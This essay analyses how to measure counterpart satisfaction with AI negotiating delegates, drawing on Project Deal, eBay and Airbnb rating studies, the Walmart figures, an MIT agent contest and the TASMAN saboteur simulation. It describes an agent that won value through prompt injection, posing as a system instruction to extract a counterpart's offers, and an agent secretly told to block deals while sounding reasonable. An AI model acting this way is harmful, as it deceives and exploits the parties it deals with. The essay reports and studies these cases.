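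Other results also suggest that knowing an AI wrote something has a limited effect. In the four experiments of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, with 556 participants, people still rated the AI's replies as more compassionate when they knew who had written them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) tested AI-written political messages. Of the participants who saw an AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label reduced this by about 1 point compared with a human label, though the plausible range runs from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8.

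None of these experiments involved bargaining over a price, but together they suggest that an AI label reduces people's sense of being understood more than it reduces an argument's persuasiveness. If so, the label would mainly worsen suppliers' survey answers about trust and listening, which matter most for relational fidelity.

The label can also affect the negotiation itself. Godazgar and colleagues had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three for ten rounds over how to split 12 points. At least two players had to agree on a split. The screen identified each opponent as "Human" or "AI", although all the players were human. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 compared with £0.88), and opponents' opening offers to them were about 0.7 points lower. They earned less even in agreements that all three players accepted. Some participants read that the AI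 was acting on behalf of a human, but this didn't clearly shrink the gap.

If suppliers behave in the same way, the delegate will face tougher opening offers than the purchasing manager did. It will then have to push back harder, and the owner will rate a more unpleasant conversation. An evaluator can't correct for this by adding half a point to every AI's score, because the label has changed what there was to rate. (The players were American strangers who met online for ten rounds. A supplier of eleven years' standing may be more forgiving.)

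### Differences that people miss

In the truck and coin experiments, satisfaction changed even though the deals did not. In Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for its employees, the deals differed but the ratings hardly did.

Each participant received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for an agent. One employee, Rowan, asked for and got an agent with the persona of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

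Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Opus, the stronger model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

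Participants randomly assigned Opus completed about two more deals each than those assigned Haiku, and prices differed by about $2.50 between the models, whether they were buying or selling. Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby for $35 in one market, while Opus sold it for $65 in another. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all of them and asked for their opinions. Fairness ratings were nearly identical for Opus and Haiku, and satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

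Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but the data don't rule out that some did. The satisfaction figure is compatible with anything from a 0.3-point disadvantage for Opus to a 0.7-point advantage. The rankings are also weak evidence, because even if 70% of people truly preferred their Opus results, a group of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

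The fairness scale may also have hidden a strong agent's advantages. It ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, those advantages could have cancelled out in the average. For example, if a participant gave a 5 when Opus overcharged a buyer and a 3 when it underpaid a seller, Opus would have averaged 4, the score for a fair deal.

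A more important limit for anyone using counterparts' reports is that the participants were mainly judging their own agents' results. The experiment therefore shows that ratings can miss real differences between deals, but not that counterparts misjudge relationships. A seller whose agent sold the bike for $27 less may still have known what she thought of the colleague who bought it.

In Project Deal, participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less for what they bought, and once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, they did not clearly sell for more either. Their colleagues may have resented the lowball offers, but Anthropic's published results don't include how the agents' style affected the people on the other side.

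People may also realize only later that they got a poor deal. If the laundry's owner learns next month that a similar laundry across town got $97,000, her satisfaction may fall, and a survey taken the morning after the negotiation would have missed the drop.

### Designing the survey around these effects

An evaluator can account for expectations by asking the owner, before the negotiation, what price she expects to get. Afterwards the hotel group can compare delegates on suppliers whose results beat or missed their forecasts by similar amounts. It should look separately at cases where the delegate immediately accepted the supplier's first offer. The delegate must not have access to the forecast, since it would be very useful to a negotiator.

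Comparisons with other suppliers matter less when people have an independent benchmark. Novemsky and Schweitzer tested this with 202 airport passengers and the same imaginary coin. Without an expert's appraisal, satisfaction was 5.94 if a friend had paid more and 3.31 if the friend had paid less, a gap of 2.63 points. The gap shrank to 1.61 when an expert had valued the coin at $120, and there was no significant gap when the valuation was $45. But the appraisal affected satisfaction even more than the friend's price did, raising the average from 2.88 with the low valuation to 6.62 with the high one. So if the hotel group includes a market price in its survey, it should take the figure from the same source for every supplier, whichever delegate the supplier dealt with. It can also ask whether the supplier has heard what others are getting.

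All the delegates in a comparison should have the same name, voice and persona. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach for research, keeping an agent's persona constant while varying whether its counterpart is a human or an AI. The hotel group would vary the delegate instead.

Every supplier should also read the same sentence before the first offer, saying that the negotiator is an AI system acting for the hotel group. That makes two delegates comparable, but the comparison with the purchasing manager is still unfair. To address this, the group could borrow the method that Townsend and colleagues used for gender, showing outside readers the same transcripts labelled "AI" or "human" at random and explaining the deception afterwards. The readers' scores would show how much the label affects ratings, but not how much it affected the suppliers' offers, which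 had already been made.

Since people are poor judges of how good their deal was, the hotel group should take the terms from the contract and ask the owner about things she witnessed, such as whether the negotiator answered her question about Sunday deliveries, gave a reason for wanting a lower price, or tried to change anything after the two sides had agreed. The group can check these answers against the transcript. If the owner reports that the negotiator ignored her question about Sundays, but the transcript contains two clear replies to it, annoyance probably affected her other answers too. The group should still ask directly about trust, because a supplier can find nothing to object to in any single message and still end up trusting the group less.

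## Who answers and who stays silent

A supplier who has already spent a morning haggling may not want to spend another ten minutes on a customer's questionnaire, and the suppliers who do answer may not be typical. *Non-response bias* is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

Suppose a delegate negotiates with 100 suppliers, and 40 of them rate it on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average is 6. Nobody knows what the other 60 think. If all of them would have given a 1, the true average for the whole hundred is

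$$\frac{40\times 6+60\times 1}{100}=3.0$$

and if all of them would have given a 7, it is 6.6. So the hotel group has a 6 in its report, and the truth could be anything from poor to nearly perfect. Asking 1,000 suppliers and getting 400 answers leaves this range exactly as wide. Only a higher response rate narrows it:

| Share of suppliers who answer (average 6) | Lowest possible true average | Highest possible true average |
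|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 5.75 | 6.05 |

The extremes are far-fetched, since 60 suppliers are unlikely to all give the same score. The bias is the share of suppliers who stayed silent, multiplied by the difference between the respondents' average and the average the silent suppliers would have given. If the silent 60 would have averaged 5, the reported 6 is too high by 0.6 × 1, or 0.6 points.

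An error of that size wouldn't matter for choosing between two delegates if it were the same for both, but a delegate's conduct can affect who answers. Suppose contented suppliers would give a 6 and annoyed ones a 3, and half of the contented suppliers reply but only a tenth of the annoyed ones. One delegate leaves 70 suppliers out of 100 contented and another leaves 50. Their true averages are 5.1 and 4.5, but their survey averages are 5.8 and 5.5, a difference less than half as large.

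### Silence on eBay

The hotel group could still learn something from the number of replies, because the better delegate got 38 and the worse one 30. Among the suppliers who replied, 92% of the better delegate's were contented, compared with 83% of the worse one's. When the silent suppliers are counted too, those shares fall to 35% and 25%, which separates the delegates more clearly.

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis counted buyers' silence as information about eBay sellers. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including the unrated ones. The result was a better predictor of whether buyers came back than the usual measure, which is the share of positive ratings among those left.

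Other research on eBay also suggests that customers who stay silent are less happy than those who leave feedback. In 2007, eBay users could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after every sale. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) looked at 742,829 users with at least one rating and found that 67% had a perfect record. They contrast this with an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood, inferred from missing ratings, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. That estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, but it suggests that some users with perfect records had probably disappointed someone.

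Bolton and colleagues recount a field experiment that is even closer to a price negotiation. Experienced eBay traders bought and sold under controlled conditions, and sellers who didn't share the gains from trade fairly received significantly less feedback. By analogy, a laundry owner who got $1,000 of the $16,000 surplus may not write back, and the hotel group would then hear mainly from suppliers its delegate had been generous to.

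Some people also fail to answer because they are on holiday, but random assignment should spread them about equally between the two delegates. If one delegate still gets far fewer replies than the other, the hotel group should find out why before it compares their averages.

### Waiting for the other side to rate first

On eBay, each side's rating appeared as soon as it was submitted, so the other side could read it before leaving its own. Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Around 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%.

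Much of this was harmless politeness. A seller would promise a good rating in return for one, and a satisfactory sale was recorded. Bad ratings followed a nastier pattern. When both sides left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had gone second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating took a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer and 2.98 days after a positive one. When the buyer complained but the seller's rating was positive, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to go first.

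By these figures, when a buyer complained first and the seller rated back, the seller's rating was also problematic at least four times out of five. Buyers paid before the goods were shipped, so they had fewer ways to misbehave than sellers, though some may have deserved the bad rating. A buyer who understood this pattern had good reason to say nothing.

Bolton and colleagues built a small laboratory market with 192 students to separate revenge from real grievances. In each of 60 rounds, three potential buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0% to 100%. The winner paid automatically, so buyers had no way to misbehave and a seller's negative rating could only be retaliation. One version copied eBay's rules. In a second, the buyer and seller rated each other at the same time, without seeing the other's rating. A third kept eBay's rules but let the buyer add a separate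 score for quality that the seller couldn't see or answer, although later buyers saw the average.

In both new versions, buyers who left a rating were about 8 percentage points more likely to make it neutral or negative, at the same quality and price. Most of the difference came from goods of middling quality, between 40% and 99%, while buyers complained about terrible goods under any rules.

Hiding the ratings also reduced the share of buyers who left one from about 80% to 68%, and the share of sellers from 60% to 34%. The separate score, which eBay chose, caused no clear drop. It also raised the total value that the market produced by 27%, while the 16% rise with simultaneous ratings could have been chance.

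Results from real marketplaces are more mixed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests much less reciprocal rating. But the average rating barely changed, and programmers received fewer ratings than before. On eBay's Brazilian site, which hid ratings for 21 days, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were problematic, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Bolton and colleagues point out that Brazil's postal service could account for some of that.

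Airbnb ran the cleaner test, a large randomised experiment on its users. For one group, the site showed each review immediately, as it always had. For the other, it hid reviews until both the guest and the host had submitted theirs. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, report that hiding reviews made users less likely to retaliate or return favours, and that ratings fell as a result. The number of reviews rose, whereas it had fallen in the laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the rise to users' curiosity about what the other side had written, or to a wish to make their own reviews visible.

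A hotel group surveying its suppliers can't count on that curiosity, because its delegate doesn't review them. Confidentiality should make the answers franker, but the group will need another way to get suppliers to reply.

### Ratings that rise over time

Some raters fear the other side, and others feel sorry for it. Holtz and Fradkin explain in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms use ratings to identify struggling participants and remove bad actors, so a bad rating can do damage. A considerate customer may round a 4 up to a 5 to spare someone trouble. Once enough customers do this, a 4 looks like a complaint, and considerate customers have even more reason to avoid giving one.

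*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. The sellers probably improved to some extent, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards. That marketplace also introduced a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while it was private, but the scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public.

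So if supplier ratings rise from 5.6 one year to 6.1 the next, after the hotel group has installed a new delegate, the group can't credit the delegate with the whole half point. It would do better to keep the old delegate for a random subset of suppliers and compare the two delegates' ratings in the same month. Keeping the scores private should also help. Inflation may be weaker for AI negotiators, because fewer people worry about getting software into trouble, but a supplier may well suspect that a purchasing manager's bonus depends on the score.

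### Suppliers who can't afford to complain

An eBay buyer who got a vengeful rating could buy elsewhere. If the hotel group is the laundry's largest customer, the owner has much more to lose. The group can punish her for her answers by dropping her at the next renewal without ever mentioning the survey, and no rule about the timing of reviews protects her against that.

If she suspects that the group tracks who replied, she may decide it's safer to give a 7 than to stay silent. In that case even the lower limit of 3.0 in the example above is too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 40 answers were honest. The marketplace studies didn't involve a small company rating its main customer's software, so the size of this effect is a guess. I expect it to be larger than on eBay for suppliers with one dominant customer, and small for those with many.

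The survey may also miss the people with the most to complain about. A company that sends its questionnaire with the signed contract leaves out everyone who walked away. Suppose a blunt delegate closes 60 deals out of 100, and those suppliers rate it 5.5 on average, while the 40 who walked away would have given it a 2. A more patient delegate closes 80 deals with an average rating of 5.2, and the other 20 suppliers would have given it a 3. The blunt delegate scores higher among suppliers who signed, but across all 100 it would average 4.1 and the patient one about 4.8.

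Similarly, in the negotiation contest between AI agents that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, opposing agents routinely walked away from one that had been told only winning mattered, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Anyone who judged that agent by its completed deals would have missed its most obvious fault, which was that it drove counterparts away.

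### The Walmart figures

Walmart first tried Pactum's chatbot in a supplier pilot, which Van Hoek and co-authors described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. PYMNTS reports on Walmart's broader experience with the chatbot, saying that it reached deals with 68% of suppliers, that 83% found it easy to use, and that nearly three in four preferred it to a person.

The 83% satisfaction figure may cover only suppliers who reached a deal. If so, and if the 68% describes the same set of negotiations, the satisfied suppliers with deals make up 83% of 68%, or 56%, of everyone the chatbot negotiated with. The satisfied share of all suppliers could then be anywhere from 56%, if none of the rest were satisfied, to 88%, if all of them were. The same calculation gives a range of 51% to 83% for the share who preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Both ranges get wider if some of the suppliers with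 deals didn't answer.

The questions matter as much as the sample. Ease of use is closest to the SVI's question about how easy it was to reach an agreement, and a negotiator can score well on that question by giving in. A supplier who prefers the chatbot is comparing it with Walmart's human buyers, and could prefer it because those buyers were slow or rude. A teaching case from Thunderbird School of Global Management about the Walmart and Maersk pilots mentions higher supplier engagement, but also difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

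Accounts of newer deployments mostly describe benefits to the buyer. According to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, Maersk's AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, and Vodafone's system saved a significant amount without reducing service quality. It would be useful to hear the Maersk supplier's view of those repeated negotiations. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's claim that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Those suppliers wait longer for their money, and a chatbot can make it very easy to agree to that.

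In a press release about a new product, Pactum (2026) says that its platform "improves supplier outcomes". The customer it quotes, SUEZ UK's head of procurement, praises faster decisions, more competition and efficiency gains, which are benefits for the buyer.

### Rules for the survey

An outside firm should collect the answers and give the hotel group only averages, as eBay did with its separate seller scores. The suppliers have to know this before they answer. Averages over two or three laundries would identify the owners, so the firm should set a minimum group size, perhaps ten. The firm also has to match the answers to prices and transcripts itself, because the hotel group can't check an owner's complaint against her transcript without learning who complained.

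The purchasing department is a poor choice for this job even if suppliers trust it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, many buyers see negotiation as their specialty and worry that automation will replace them. That gives them a reason to want the software to score badly, while the managers who bought it have a reason to want it to score well.

Every supplier should get the survey on the same schedule, for example one day after the last message and again three months later. A fixed schedule prevents anyone from timing the survey for a good moment, such as the week a large payment arrives. The second date should fall well away from the next renewal, when a supplier has the most reason to be careful.

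The schedule should start from the last message rather than the signature, so that it includes impasses. This shouldn't be technically difficult. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises live dashboards of active, agreed and declined suppliers, so a buyer with such a system already has the list. The same page suggests a pilot of around 150 negotiations. If 68% reached a deal, as at Walmart, about 48 would end without one, enough to make asking those suppliers worthwhile. The hotel group should report these suppliers' answers separately as well as in the total, because some impasses are unavoidable and a delegate that rightly refused a bad price may still get a low mark for it.

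Next to every average, the group should publish how many suppliers the delegate negotiated with, how many received the survey and how many answered, split by delegate and by whether there was a deal. Readers can then work out the possible range. These counts also make it easier to spot when suppliers were left out on purpose, which is a form of gaming.

Finally, the outside firm should pick some of the silent suppliers at random and try much harder to reach them. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The coupon led to more reviews, and the additional ones were more negative on average. They may have done little for the market, since they didn't increase nights sold or improve the quality of later stays, but an evaluator's aim is to learn what silent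 people think.

In the example with 40 answers averaging 6, suppose the firm phones 15 of the 60 silent suppliers and reaches 12, who give an average rating of 4.5. The best estimate for all 100 is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4.5, or 5.1. If the three it couldn't reach would all have given a 1, the estimate falls to about 4.7, and if they would all have given a 7, it rises to 5.4. The random choice of which 15 to call could shift the estimate by roughly another 0.4 points either way, assuming that silent suppliers' ratings typically differ from their average by about 1.5 points. Even with both uncertainties, the range is far narrower than the original 3.0 to 6.6. If the firm pays suppliers for their time, it should pay the same whatever they answer, and they should know that the hotel group will never see who was paid.

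## Ratings given by AI counterparts

If an AI agent negotiates for the supplier, the evaluator doesn't have to chase the supplier for a response. Suppose the laundry's owner sends a language model to the next renewal, with instructions to accept nothing below $88,000. The hotel group can give the model the SVI right after the last message, and the model will answer all 16 questions, including the one about losing face, even if the talks ended in an impasse. The evaluator gets a rating of 6, but the owner may not even know that the negotiation is over.

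That 6 could be a forecast of what the owner will think once she has read the contract, which can be checked against her own answer. It could also be a judgement of the transcript, which another model could make just as well by reading the same messages. Or it could come mostly from the agent's instructions. A model told to defend a proud family firm might give a 4 to the same messages that a model told to be pragmatic would give a 6. An evaluator can test for this by keeping the transcript fixed and changing the instructions. If the score changes, the instructions produced part of it.

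The hotel group mostly needs the forecast, because it wants the owner's goodwill. Her agent isn't well placed to make it. The agent has her minimum price, but it has no record of the eleven good years or the Sunday wedding unless she wrote them down. Still, the agent's own score can matter to the hotel group if the agent stores it and uses it in the next negotiation.

### The MIT competition

The largest set of such ratings comes from the contest that Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT. The participants' instructions had to work in any role. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the value it created jointly with its counterpart, the number of messages it needed and its counterparts' subjective value. They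 measured subjective value by having the counterpart agents answer questions from the SVI.

An earlier version of the paper reported about 120,000 negotiations in the contest, while a later one by Vaccaro and colleagues reports 180,098, with 278 participants. The difference seems to be the preliminary round. In the final round, each pair of the 197 agents met twice in each of three exercises, which makes 115,836 negotiations. In the preliminary round, each pair of the 254 agents met twice in one exercise, which adds 64,262, for a total of 180,098.

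By the same arithmetic, each finalist took part in 1,176 negotiations. If only 2% of the variation in ratings were due to the agent, an average of that many ratings would have a reliability of 0.96, much higher than a hotel group could get from 40 suppliers. But all of the ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. The raters had different instructions, but if GPT-4o-mini tends to give higher ratings for long, polite messages, that bias affects all 1,176 ratings and doesn't average out.

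Counterparts gave low ratings to Inject+Voss, an agent that used prompt injection. As MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes, the agent sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers from opening to final and promising that the answers would stay hidden. When the counterpart later proposed something worse than the final offer it had disclosed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. In the earlier version of the paper, the agent was the best at claiming value and its ratings were in the bottom 4%. In the later version, it was one of the best and its ratings were in the bottom 12%. It is unclear from the ratings whether counterparts were responding to the deception or to the poor terms that followed from it.

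According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner was NegoMate, evidently the agent that prepared at length before bargaining. It earned the most points in the employment and rental exercises and got the second-highest ratings.

Another successful agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to act as a therapist rather than a negotiator and to put building rapport above everything else. It also had instructions to use whatever it learned by listening "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". Its counterparts gave it good ratings. A human supplier might also rate it well the next morning, but feel differently after learning why it had listened. The contest could not test this, because every negotiation was a single encounter and the agents carried no memory into the next.

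### Why warm agents did well

To measure warmth, Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised friendliness, empathy and understanding. One of the researchers checked a subset of the scores. Warm agents got higher ratings and also did better economically across all negotiations, because they closed enough extra deals to make up for keeping less in each one.

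In the rental and employment exercises, an impasse was worth 500 points to each side, out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations at an average of 1,900 points, and a cold agent closes 70% at 2,100. Counting impasses, the warm agent averages 1,760 points and the cold one 1,620. But if an impasse had been worth 1,500 points, the cold agent would have been ahead, by 1,920 to 1,860. So a hotel group with four other laundries nearby has less financial reason to want the warm agent.

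The deals may also explain part of the ratings. A counterpart that has just failed to reach an agreement has less to be satisfied with, so an agent that causes fewer impasses could get a better average rating without being any more likeable. The agent's manner may matter too. In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, expressed thanks more often and used more positive language, all of which were associated with higher ratings. But a language model judged the instructions to be warm, another wrote the warm messages, and the same kind of model then rated them. Only a comparison with people can show whether human counterparts would respond to warmth from software in the same way.

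### What agreement with human ratings permits

In a validation study, Vaccaro and colleagues compared AI-simulated ratings of subjective value with human ones and found a correlation of 0.576. They call this correlation strong and say it suggests that their findings extend to negotiations involving people.

Squaring 0.576 gives 0.33, so the AI ratings account for a third of the variation in the human ones. If both kinds of rating follow bell curves, the AI and the human will agree on which of two randomly chosen negotiations was better about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes the AI ratings useful for spotting a delegate that nearly everyone dislikes, but not much use for predicting how one laundry owner feels. If owners' answers typically differ from their average by one point, knowing the AI's rating only reduces the evaluator's typical error to 0.82 points.

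Whether 0.576 is a good correlation also depends on how well people agree with each other. The AI's rating would be nearly as good as a second person's if two people's ratings of the same negotiation correlated at 0.6, but a poor substitute if they correlated at 0.9.

A correlation between AI and human ratings doesn't show whether one is consistently higher than the other. An AI rater that adds 1.5 points to every human answer would still correlate perfectly with the humans, so an AI's 6 may correspond to an owner's 4.5. The correlation also doesn't show whether the AI ranks *delegates* correctly. If its errors are random across negotiations, they cancel out in each delegate's average, and the averages will agree with people's better than the single ratings do. But averaging doesn't remove errors that follow a delegate's style, so the AI could rank the more talkative delegate higher every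 time.

The figure is also specific to the models and instructions that produced it, and a test of GPT-4o-mini can't show how newer models would do. They may predict people's answers better, but more capable agents might also follow their instructions more closely, so their ratings would reflect those instructions more.

### Ratings with a saboteur in the room

The MIT ratings cannot be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows how satisfied a piece of software should be. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* avoids this problem by making one negotiator a saboteur. In its simulation, called TASMAN, five language-model agents negotiate over a project such as permits for small freight depots in Chicago. They negotiate five issues with four options each, and a deal needs the support of four of the five parties within 15 rounds. One party, an aviation safety board in most of the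 experiments, has secret instructions to prevent any agreement while sounding reasonable. The same five parties play 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and it carries only these scores into the next game.

Trust is close to what the SVI's relationship questions measure, though it isn't the same as satisfaction. Here an evaluator can check an honest agent's trust ratings, which are right if the saboteur gets the lowest score.

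The experiment compares three ways of producing the scores. With the free-form method, the agent picks its own criteria and reports a number. With the rubric, it works out five quantities:

- how often the party's refusal helped to sink a proposal that one more vote would have saved
- how much support its own proposals got
- how often it refused when few others did
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
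- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The agent then chooses a weight for each. Under both of these methods, the new trust score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest assessment.

The third method, the *beta reputation system*, leaves the agent only the counting. It reports how many good and bad observations it made of each party, and ordinary code turns the accumulated counts, $p$ good and $n$ bad, into a score:

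$$\text{trust}=\frac{p+1}{p+n+2}$$

With 6 good and 2 bad observations, the score is

$$\frac{6+1}{6+2+2}=0.70$$

The simple share of good observations would be 0.75. The formula adds one good and one bad act to what the agent has actually seen, so a stranger scores 0.5 and a single good act does not earn a perfect score.

TASMAN's code also scales the observations an agent reports from one game to a total of one, so an agent cannot ruin a counterpart's reputation by listing forty complaints from a single game. Six good and two bad acts in a first game count as 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of 1.75/3, or 0.58. Before adding each new game's evidence, the code shrinks the old evidence by a tenth. A party that kept up the same three-to-one conduct would approach a score of 0.71.

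The instructions for counting are the most useful part for a hotel group. Keeping a commitment counts as good, and so does accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions. It counts as bad to raise a new objection without explanation after the other side has dealt with the old one. Refusing, standing firm and repeating a proposal don't count as bad by themselves, and polite language doesn't count as good. A laundry's agent with these instructions would have little reason to rate the delegate poorly for citing three rival quotes and holding out for $90,000.

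### Whether honest hard bargainers got the blame

By the fifth game, all three methods gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, compared with 25% for random scores. These results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, two small models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Over all 20 games, the best method depended on the model. Free-form ratings identified the saboteur about 98% of the time with Gemini but only 75% to 89% with Grok, while rubric ratings did so 74% to 77% of the time with Gemini and 95% to 97% with Grok. The beta system identified the saboteur 89% to 96% of the time with both models.

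Two of the four honest parties in these games were hard bargainers, instructed to turn down packages that barely cleared their minimum. Gemini treated them badly when it used the rubric. In those games, when it voted on an acceptable proposal from a party with a low trust score, the proposer was the saboteur only 27% to 30% of the time and was usually an honest hard bargainer. With every other combination of model and method, the proposer was the saboteur in 69% to 100% of such votes.

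This could happen because the rubric mostly counts refusals and failed proposals, and an honest party that holds out for more produces plenty of both. The saboteur's average rubric score from Gemini was also only 0.15 below that of the honest parties, so a small error could reverse the order. Yet Grok did well with the same rubric, so an evaluator can't assume that a rubric that works with one model will be fair to firm negotiators when another model applies it.

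Ratings also varied with the rater's own role. When Grok agents gave free-form ratings and had instructions on how to act on trust, those in the hard-bargaining role gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, while those in the cooperative role gave it 0.31. In their private reasoning, hard bargainers often took constant refusal as a sign of reliability, while cooperative agents took it as unwillingness to compromise. The same organisations always played the same roles, so something else about them may have contributed, but the difference looks very much like an effect of the prompt. The rubric and the beta system, which give all raters a common definition, mostly removed it.

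### What the ratings changed

The agents in TASMAN acted on their trust scores to some extent. When a proposal was good enough for the voter, they accepted it about half the time if it came from a trusted party and 19% to 42% of the time if it came from a distrusted one. But trust scores significantly raised the share of games that ended in a deal only when the agents also had instructions on how to use the scores.

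In one set of games, Grok agents with beta scores reached a deal 35.5% of the time. When the experimenters added such instructions and kept the scores the same, the rate rose to 66%. The instructions didn't help when every score was fixed at 0.5, so the scores carried useful information. Gemini benefited much less, and in most of the votes where its refusal blocked a deal, it ignored or set aside its trust scores.

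A low score from the laundry's agent may therefore lose the hotel group the next contract or have no effect, depending on which model the laundry uses and on a paragraph of instructions that the hotel group will never see.

### The habits of language models as raters

Ratings can shift when the wording around them changes. Grok's free-form scores identified the saboteur 75% of the time when the agents had no instructions on using trust, and 89% when they did. The instructions also changed the negotiations, so the ratings alone may not explain the whole rise. Agents also identified the saboteur 14 percentage points more often when they began by trusting everyone at 0.1 than when they began at 0.9.

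With the free-form method, agents also revised the weights of their criteria after 98% to 99% of games, moving about 30% of the weight each time. Some of these changes may be sensible responses to the last game. But if the laundry's agent rates a delegate mainly on consistency in March and on willingness to compromise in September, the hotel group can't conclude from a change in score that the delegate has changed.

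The AI counterparts were also lenient. Without the extra instructions, Grok's free-form ratings rose for everybody over the 20 games, and even the saboteur ended up at 0.62. Under the beta system, the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 despite wrecking every deal, because agents reported much less bad evidence about it than good evidence about the others. That is close to the 0.5 a stranger gets, and it looked bad only next to the 0.75 to 0.80 that honest parties got. This is a good reason to use AI ratings for comparing delegates and not for deciding whether one is acceptable.

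*Personality engineering with AI agents* cites an experiment by Kirshner and co-authors in which language-model agents bargaining for themselves were more likely than people to reach a deal. If an agent settles more easily than its owner would, it may also be quicker to say it is satisfied, but the experiment didn't test this.

A rater might also favour messages that the same model wrote. TASMAN allows a partial check, because some games paired honest agents on one model with a saboteur on the other. In one set of games, Grok raters identified a Gemini saboteur 5.4 percentage points more often than a Grok saboteur. Gemini raters also identified the Gemini saboteur more often, by 6.5 points, because Grok was better at hiding sabotage. An evaluator who used only Grok raters could easily have mistaken this difference for favouritism. Favouritism could still affect ratings of satisfaction, where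 there is no saboteur to find and more room for taste.

### Checking an AI rater

Before relying on a laundry agent's rating of 6, the evaluator should give the model the same transcript several times, rewording the questions, changing their order and varying the role in the instructions. Repeating the identical request shows little. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and at the low value used in the MIT contest, 0.20, a model will tend to repeat its answer whether or not it is right. A rewording that raises every delegate's score by half a point doesn't affect a comparison, but if it raises the chatty delegate's score and not the terse one's, the ranking depends on the wording.

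It also helps to include a few transcripts in which the delegate's conduct is already known, as TASMAN does. In one, the delegate agrees to a delivery schedule and later denies having done so. In another, it refuses four offers and explains each refusal truthfully. A rater that scores the second delegate below the first isn't suitable.

The next step is to change the rating model. Suppose delegates A and B run on different models, and the evaluator has each of these models rate both delegates:

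| Rating model | Delegate A | Delegate B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind A | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| The model behind B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

If the two models favour their own text equally, A's real lead is the average, 0.3, and favouritism adds or subtracts 0.3. Ratings from a third model that powers neither delegate would help check that assumption. Agreement among all three still wouldn't be proof, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

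The evaluator should pick negotiations at random and ask the people whom the agents represent to read the messages and the contract, then answer the same questions as their agents without seeing the agents' answers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* recommends treating data from AI negotiations as informative about people but not interchangeable with human data, and using a smaller human sample to correct the larger AI one.

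Suppose AI agents rate all 400 of a delegate's negotiations at an average of 5.9, and 50 randomly chosen owners answer too. The owners average 5.1, while their own agents averaged 5.8. The sampled negotiations were therefore slightly worse than usual by the AI's reckoning, and the evaluator can adjust the owners' average for that. If both sets of ratings have the same spread and correlate at 0.576, the best estimate is

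$$5.1+0.576\times(5.9-5.8)\approx 5.16$$

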